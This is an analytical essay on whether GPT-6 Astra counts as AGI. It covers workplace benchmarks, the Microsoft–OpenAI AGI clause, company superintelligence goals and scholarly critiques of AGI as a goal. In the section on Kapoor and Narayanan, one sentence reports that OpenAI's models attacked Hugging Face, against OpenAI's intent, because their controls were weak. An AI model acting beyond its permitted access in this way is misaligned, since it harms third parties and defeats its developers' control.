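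The best test of Astra against human workers comes from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Its staff gave models tasks from their own jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. The models had to gather context and use tools, which most benchmarks barely test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, averaged 65%.

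In a second trial in November, none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model Brockman had called AGI, averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

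A model that scores 65% could not necessarily do 65% of the jobs, because a report that contains two-thirds of what an employer needs is still unfinished, and someone has to find and fix its faults. But Epoch is one small organisation whose staff do unusually difficult analytical work. A model that falls short there might outperform people at routine bookkeeping or customer service, which account for far more of the economy. The trial is strong evidence that Astra cannot replace skilled researchers, but weaker evidence about work in general.

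The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of employers. Its testers give AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, data analysis and web design, and compare the results with paid professionals' work. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best model, Claude Fable 5, did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects. That was about six times the best rate when the index began, but far short of a majority. The results predate Astra. The projects also lean towards visual and audio work, so the rate might be higher for ordinary office tasks.

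Researchers also disagree about which work to test. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise benchmarks that choose industries by their share of the economy. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in areas where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity and trading, and they deliberately leave out government and real estate. This selection is sensible for a customer choosing a model to buy, but it is the wrong sample for testing the Charter's definition, because a system could lead in all of these areas and still do only a small part of the economy's work.

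None of these trials includes physical work, which the Charter's definition does not exclude. If, say, 60% of all pay went to work that people can do at a computer, a model without a body would have to outperform people at work earning more than five-sixths of that pay to exceed half of the total. No published result for Astra is close to that share.

The claim is easier to defend under OpenAI's looser description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which Constantin gives as the company's definition, because a system that can improve a famous result about prime numbers is smarter than nearly everyone in at least one sense. People who had worked on AGI for decades still disagreed. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, said that Astra did only what he could do himself, but faster, and lacked a creative spark. Google's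 Blaise Agüera y Arcas still held that AGI had arrived years earlier.

These findings may not hold for long. Anthropic's best model improved from 65% to 82% between the October and November reports, if Epoch kept its tasks and grading the same. At that rate, a model could meet the standard for many of Epoch's tasks within months, though the last faults may be the hardest to remove.

If Brockman is nevertheless right, the Charter's stop-and-assist commitment becomes awkward for OpenAI. Claude Fable 5.1 was already available when Astra launched, and it matched Astra on Epoch's work tasks. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra only two points ahead on Epoch's overall index of capabilities, 166 to 164, and three points behind on software engineering. If Astra was AGI, Anthropic reached AGI at about the same time and had been within two years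 of it since 2024. OpenAI never announced that it had considered whether the commitment applied to Anthropic. It could fairly reply that nobody knew in 2024 how likely Anthropic was to reach AGI so soon, and that the commitment covers only a rival that gets close to AGI before OpenAI does. But the commitment was meant to prevent the kind of race in which two companies reach AGI at almost the same time.

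### What a declaration would once have triggered

Brockman's remark would not have been enough under any version of the Microsoft agreement, because the president's personal opinion was never the test. A formal declaration about Astra would have had very different effects at different times:

| Terms in force | Who would have decided | Effect on Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | The nonprofit's board | No licence to Astra. Accounts differ on whether it would have kept its licences to earlier models |
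| 2023 to October 2025 | The board, or OpenAI with Microsoft's agreement under the profit test | No rights to Astra after the board's declaration, by most accounts. Passing the profit test would have ended its rights to new technology |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | The expert panel, after a declaration by OpenAI | It would have kept its licence to Astra through 2032 but lost its exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods |
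| Since 27 April 2026 | Nobody, as far as is publicly known | OpenAI's payments continue through 2030. The position on research methods is unclear |

Under the first two sets of terms, a declaration of AGI would have stopped Microsoft from selling Astra to its cloud customers. Fortune reported in 2025 that Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause and had considered walking away from talks on a new deal. By September 2026 that restriction no longer applied, and OpenAI offered Astra through both Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. Under the October 2025 terms, Amazon could not have offered ordinary access to the model until the panel had verified AGI.

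Astra also exposes a weakness in the profit test. OpenAI had to show that a system could generate about $100 billion in profits, but it now replaces its systems quickly. Epoch was testing GPT-6.2 Astra within eleven weeks of GPT-6 Astra's launch. If each version counted as a separate system and sold only until the next one appeared, it would have had to earn profits at a rate of nearly $490 billion a year. The threshold would have been much easier to reach if all the versions counted as one system. The public information about the 2023 contract doesn't settle how versions should have been counted.

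The expert panel would have had to weigh Epoch's results against Astra's mathematics, with no guidance in the published terms on how much weight to give either. OpenAI's president would have been arguing that AGI had arrived while independent testers were finding that the model could not do their jobs. Under the Charter's definition, the panel should probably have ruled against OpenAI, which would then have continued to pay.

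### Superintelligence as a company goal

Several companies now aim for "superintelligence", which usually means AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. Meta put its AI research into a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and Mark Zuckerberg promised a "personal superintelligence" for everyone, much as OpenAI later promised a personal AGI.

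Microsoft changed its goal as a direct result of its contract with OpenAI. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI business, said the October 2025 agreement was crucial in "freeing us up to be able to pursue superintelligence independently" (Dellinger, 2026, *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*). He wants Microsoft to rank with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the top four laboratories. He expects superintelligence to be the most valuable technology ever, so he thinks Microsoft cannot depend on another company for it indefinitely.

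Superintelligence appeals to companies as a new goal. A company whose president has announced AGI needs a further aim to justify its spending, and superintelligence is distant enough that nobody will soon ask whether the company has achieved it. But the term is no more exact than AGI. Musser reports that many people now use AGI to mean superintelligence, although AGI's early advocates kept the two apart. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. On this view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first language models were general but barely articulate. The parties to a contract that depended on superintelligence would have to settle the same questions about tasks, comparison groups and judges.

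### OpenAI's prospectus

On 8 June 2026, the day Altman and Pachocki published their plan, OpenAI announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of the filing that contains its prospectus. It had not decided when to sell shares, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Investors cannot read a confidential draft, so the submission did not reveal how OpenAI describes AGI to them. US rules require a company to publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts formally marketing its shares.

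A public filing could resolve questions that OpenAI's announcements have left open. Companies normally have to attach their most important contracts, and the agreement with Microsoft would almost certainly qualify. Even if partly redacted, the agreement might show whether Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods still depends on AGI, and whether the expert panel still exists. OpenAI would also have to describe its public benefit, which is difficult without explaining what AGI means.

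OpenAI would have to be more careful in a prospectus than Brockman was with reporters, because investors can sue over a false statement of fact in one. A sincere opinion is much harder to challenge in court, particularly if it leaves readers to decide for themselves. If OpenAI wrote that it had built AGI as its Charter defines it, the company's lawyers would need evidence that Astra meets that definition.

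## How scholars interpret AGI in company documents

Lawyers ask whether a company's statements about AGI are true and whether anyone can enforce them. Scholars in science and technology studies, the field that examines how technology and society shape each other, instead study how a picture of the future affects people before anyone can know whether it is accurate, for instance by persuading them to invest.

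### AGI as a shared vision

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" in 2009, in a study of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Nerlich (2015) explains that they used it to connect national technology projects with a country's sense of its identity. The US government promoted nuclear power as "Atoms for Peace", while South Korea made it part of a plan for national development. An imaginary in this sense can be carried out, and both countries built reactors.

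Jasanoff broadened the definition of imaginaries in a 2015 book. *Shaping the future*, by Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, quotes her description of them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". These visions also had to rest on shared ideas about the kind of society that science and technology could bring about. A common belief that AI will free people from disease and drudgery, unlike a forecast that AI will write most software by 2030, could become an imaginary if leaders keep proclaiming it and laws, budgets or company charters keep it in place.

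The 2015 version of the concept covers companies as well as nations, but companies lack a state's sources of authority, such as elections, territory and force. Barkett (2026) argues in *The Compulsory Imaginary* that it still applies to companies because a chief executive's essay, like a government's science policy, can present one future as natural and one institution as the right one to lead people there. However, voters can replace a government but not a company's leadership.

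The company documents fit the definition to very different degrees:

| Text | Do many people share the vision? | Is it public? | What keeps it in place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | The hopes, yes; the definition, hardly | Yes | OpenAI's agreement with California to keep publishing it |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's certificates of incorporation | Similar hopes in different terms | Yes, though few people read them | Directors' legal duties, and limits on who can amend the text |
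| Google DeepMind's mission | Probably, because it is so broad | Yes | Nothing outside the company |
| The Microsoft–OpenAI contract | No, it served two companies | No, apart from the 2019 version and what leaked | The courts, until the companies amend it |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all hope that very capable AI will cure diseases and make people richer, but they don't share a definition of AGI, and Anthropic mostly avoids the term. This matters less than it might seem, because an "imaginary", the concept Barkett applies to AGI, requires agreement about a future society rather than about the machine that produces it. A bigger gap is the lack of evidence that the public shares the companies' vision. Barkett studied what company leaders wrote, not how readers responded, and therefore calls AGI an "imaginary-in-formation". Research that Barkett cites suggests that people outside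 the industry, particularly in poorer countries, put more weight on caution, fairness and local control.

The contract is the hardest document to read as part of a shared vision, since it was neither public nor widely shared. But a court could have enforced it, which made it more binding than anything OpenAI had said in public. It makes more sense as evidence of what the companies meant by AGI when payments depended on the term. They ended the AGI condition on payments in April 2026, and six weeks later OpenAI's leaders were promising everyone on Earth a personal AGI, so the public vision evidently did not depend on the contract.

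Barkett's own evidence comes from two essays that appeared a few weeks apart in 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett finds the same four moves in both:

- **Disclaiming prophecy, then prophesying.** Amodei criticises leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to predict a doubling of the human lifespan.
- **Treating AI as the next stage of history.** Altman puts the "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, although its arrival depends on decisions by particular companies and investors.
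- **Admitting risks and moving on.** Altman concedes that the story will not be "entirely positive" and adds in the same sentence that the upside is tremendous.
- **Leaving the business out.** Neither writer discusses revenue or obligations to investors, but readers know who is building the technology.

Barkett concludes that a company's position at the frontier pushes its leaders towards this kind of writing, because two rivals with different cultures wrote so similarly. Two essays are thin evidence. Altman and Amodei had also worked together at OpenAI for years, which may explain the resemblance more simply. Amodei wrote his essay specifically about AI's benefits, after a long period of concentrating on its risks, so it is a poor guide to how he treats danger. Barkett suggests studying Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI next, which would be a better test.

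Barkett wants settings in which AI companies have to appear openly as commercial actors. The stock market is now one such setting, where Anthropic's prospectus, for example, had to cover its losses as well as the benefits it hopes to bring humanity. But a prospectus is written for investors, and Barkett is more concerned about people in poorer countries, who appear in both essays as beneficiaries of AI and have no say in what the companies build.

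### Promises, money and obligations

A related body of research, the sociology of expectations, concerns the practical effects of promises about technology. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) recommend looking "at" the future instead of "into" it, by which they mean studying how people use predictions to raise money, coordinate work and manage uncertainty, rather than whether the predictions are right.

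*Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) describes how promises turn into requirements. A scientist's promise attracts a sponsor, the sponsor sets targets, and the scientist then has to deliver what had only been a possibility. Brown and Michael, drawing on Van Lente's work, call technological promise "a tacit contractual language". OpenAI's history follows this pattern closely, and the AGI clause made the tacit contract an actual one. Microsoft's first billion dollars came in 2019, and by 2022 OpenAI's staff were working towards a revenue target.

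The clause also complicates the theory, because part of OpenAI's promise eventually put investors off. They still wanted to own a share of a company that might build AGI, but not with rights that ended when it succeeded.

Brown and Michael, who studied animal-to-human organ transplants, also warn that people tend to revise old expectations to fit what happened later. Delaware's attorney general did this when she traced OpenAI's AGI mission to 2015, and so did Altman when he said of AGI, "we never defined that". Such revisions are easier to catch when readers can compare them with written documents.

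Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, takes a harsher view of these promises. "Deep hype" surrounds a transformation so distant and ill-defined that nobody can check the promise now, so it keeps attracting money and attention for much longer than ordinary hype about a product that will soon succeed or fail. Belsunces Gonçalves counts AGI as deep hype because it is unclear what it is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. In September 2024, for example, Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and four months later he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a related complaint, that the promise of imminent AGI tilts many debates about AI's effects on society.

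The diagnosis best fits promises without dates. A promise with a date can be seen to fail once the date passes. For example, DeepMind's Shane Legg estimated in 2011 a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. A more basic problem is that sound forecasts also attract investment, so attracting investment doesn't show that a promise is hype.

Belsunces Gonçalves also ties AGI to a "cyberlibertarian" programme that rejects democratic regulation, partly by crediting Goertzel, a critic of the centralised state, with coining the term, although Gubrud had used it earlier. But Altman and Amodei have called for government action on AI. Belsunces Gonçalves would reply that companies can use such calls to shape the rules in their favour. That is a reasonable suspicion, but it is a different charge from opposing regulation.

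### Whether AGI is a good goal

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres object to the goal of building AGI. In a 2024 paper they link it to seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they call "TESCREAL" from the movements' initials. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), they argue that the first eugenicists tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children, and that twentieth-century eugenicists then developed transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves. They say the other movements inherited transhumanism's interest in intelligence and its hope of utopia, and that these movements' billionaire supporters paid for much of the work on AGI. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these beliefs.

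In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative, given how loosely the beliefs are connected. Their adherents disagree sharply, for example, about whether to speed AI up or slow it down. Historical links to eugenics are also weak evidence against the goal of building AGI. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also pioneered modern statistics, and people don't reject correlation for that reason. These links can still point to assumptions worth checking. The name AGI partly echoes the "g factor" of IQ testing, and a single scale of intelligence is the kind of idea that Gebru and Torres distrust.

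They also argue, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, that the language of "benefiting humanity" helps companies evade accountability. OpenAI's record is mixed. Humanity cannot sue over the Charter, but OpenAI's charitable mission gave Delaware's attorney general a reason to intervene in the restructuring on behalf of "all of humanity", which she could not have done for the customers of an ordinary software company.

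Gebru and Torres's argument about safety testing is stronger and does not depend on the history. Engineers test a product against its intended uses. A bridge has a maximum load, and a medical device has a list of conditions it treats. A system meant to do everything has no defined set of uses to test against, so they conclude that nobody can test it properly. AI companies reduce this problem by testing general models for particular dangers, such as helping with cyberattacks, but these tests cover only dangers that someone has thought of.

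Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also want researchers to drop AGI as their guiding goal, and they rely less on its history. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

1. **Illusion of consensus.** People use the same term and wrongly assume that they want the same thing.
2. **Bad science.** Vague concepts produce claims that no experiment could refute.
3. **Presumed neutrality.** Researchers treat a choice about values as a technical one. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence is one of their examples.
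4. **Goal lottery.** Luck or financial incentives select a goal that lacks scientific or social merit.
5. **Generality debt.** Calling a system "general" lets its developers put off deciding what it is for.
6. **Exclusion.** Affected communities, other disciplines and researchers without huge computers have little say in the goal.

In 2019, OpenAI and Microsoft adopted a definition of AGI that both could accept and left the hard questions for later, creating something like a "generality debt". They then revised the terms three times in seven years.

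Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific and more varied goals, and a bigger role for outsiders in choosing them. They do not think a better definition of AGI, such as the one Morris and colleagues proposed, would be enough, because a single unifying goal conflicts with variety and the term now has too many utopian and apocalyptic associations to be useful. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest that it be to support and benefit human beings.

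That goal is less specific than OpenAI's definition of AGI. Google DeepMind has adopted something close to it, and its current mission gives outsiders very little to check. A named goal such as AGI is more useful to critics. When Brockman suggested that AGI had arrived, they could compare GPT-6 Astra with the Charter's definition and ask what had become of the promise to help a rival. But they could not make him use that definition, and he called AGI a "spiritual concept". A company would be easier to hold to account for a more specific goal, such as halving the time it takes to develop a drug. Accountability is therefore a reason to name AGI rather than nothing, but it also supports the call for specific goals.

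### Whether AGI's arrival would matter

In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (May 2025), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan discuss what would follow if a company did build AGI. They contrast it with the atomic bomb. Nobody at the Manhattan Project could doubt whether a bomb had exploded, and its use changed world politics at once. They expect people to disagree about whether AGI exists, and they expect its economic effects to take decades, as those of electricity did, because businesses must first develop products, retrain staff and reorganise their work.

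Kapoor and Narayanan think the Charter's definition describes the state of the world rather than a property of an AI system. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. They argue that society should not and will not allow this, so no AI, however capable, can do the whole job. Morris and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by requiring only a demonstration of ability. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that no laboratory can imitate real workplaces well enough for a convincing demonstration.

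They conclude that a declaration of AGI would be "not an actionable event" and would have no implications for businesses. There was one important exception when they wrote this: Microsoft could have lost its rights to the new system if OpenAI's board had declared AGI. But the exception fits their argument quite well, because the consequences would have come from the contract, much as turning 18 matters mainly because of laws. After the companies removed the condition on payments, Brockman could announce the AGI era with no known legal effect.

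Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about safety is weaker. They distinguish capability, what a system can do, from power, what its environment allows it to do, and argue that people can withhold power from even very capable systems. But in 2026, OpenAI's models gained the power to attack Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not intended, because the models were capable and the controls were weak. Capability and power are therefore harder to separate than the argument requires.

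Kapoor and Narayanan also allow that they could be wrong about AI systems that improve themselves, and they want early warning if they are. Definitions of AGI would not provide that warning, because a system could meet them without being able to speed up AI research. Anthropic's threshold for progress "attributable to AI" is much closer to what they want, and the company could report that it had met the threshold without deciding whether any system was AGI.

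### Vagueness in long contracts

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not specify what should happen in every possible future. Nearly all long contracts are incomplete, because the parties cannot foresee everything and writing it all down would be too expensive. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that it therefore matters a great deal who has the right to decide what the contract leaves open. OpenAI and Microsoft gave that right to OpenAI's board in 2019, and in 2025 they added an expert panel to check its decision.

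Leaving AGI vague may have been sensible at first. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detailed test would have cost $20 million to negotiate and a dispute over a vague definition would cost the two companies $200 million. At a 5% chance of a dispute, the vague definition had an expected cost of $10 million and was the cheaper choice, but if the chance later rose to 50%, its expected cost was $100 million and the detailed test was cheaper. The companies roughly followed this pattern. They accepted a loose definition when AGI seemed remote, and as it seemed to get closer they added a financial test, then a panel, and finally fixed dates for payments.

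A detailed test for AGI written in 2019 might also have proved unreliable. Its drafters could easily have chosen professional exams, which GPT-4 was passing by 2023 even though it still couldn't do most jobs.

This defence has limits. Vague terms such as "reasonable efforts" are common in contracts and work because courts and businesses have long experience of applying them, but nobody has such experience with AGI. The defence also depends on both parties having accepted the uncertainty and being able to renegotiate. The public cannot renegotiate the Charter, so when its terms are vague, OpenAI usually decides what they mean.

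### What evidence could settle

Some of the criticism rests on doubts about whether AGI is possible, and later progress in AI has weakened it. In August 2025 Belsunces Gonçalves described AGI as lacking "technical feasibility". Two months later Khoja and Hiscott argued that AI was about halfway to AGI, and that the rest would mostly take ordinary research and engineering. OpenAI's founding announcement forecast that AI might one day match people on virtually every intellectual task, and GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics suggest that this forecast was credible. But Epoch's workplace trials suggest that it has not fully come true, and mathematical ability is not evidence that AGI will benefit everyone.

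How fast AI spreads through the economy is also a factual question. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra says the outside world might slow AI down because developers have to wait for their systems to fail in real use before they can learn from the failures, and because people may not want to be test subjects. Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that the spread will take decades will have been wrong if businesses hand over large parts of their work within a few years of a model's release, and right if very capable models go mostly unused. Surveys could show how many people share the companies' vision, and financial records could show how much of the early funding for AGI came from the movements that Gebru and Torres describe.

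Other disagreements would remain no matter how much data was available. Even if everyone accepted that AGI would double incomes within twenty years and carry a 5% chance of catastrophe, they could still disagree about whether to build it and whether a private company should be allowed to make that choice. The dispute over how to define AGI is partly of this kind. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that people who disagree about which abilities count as intelligence often disagree about which abilities are worth having, and a better test would not change their minds.
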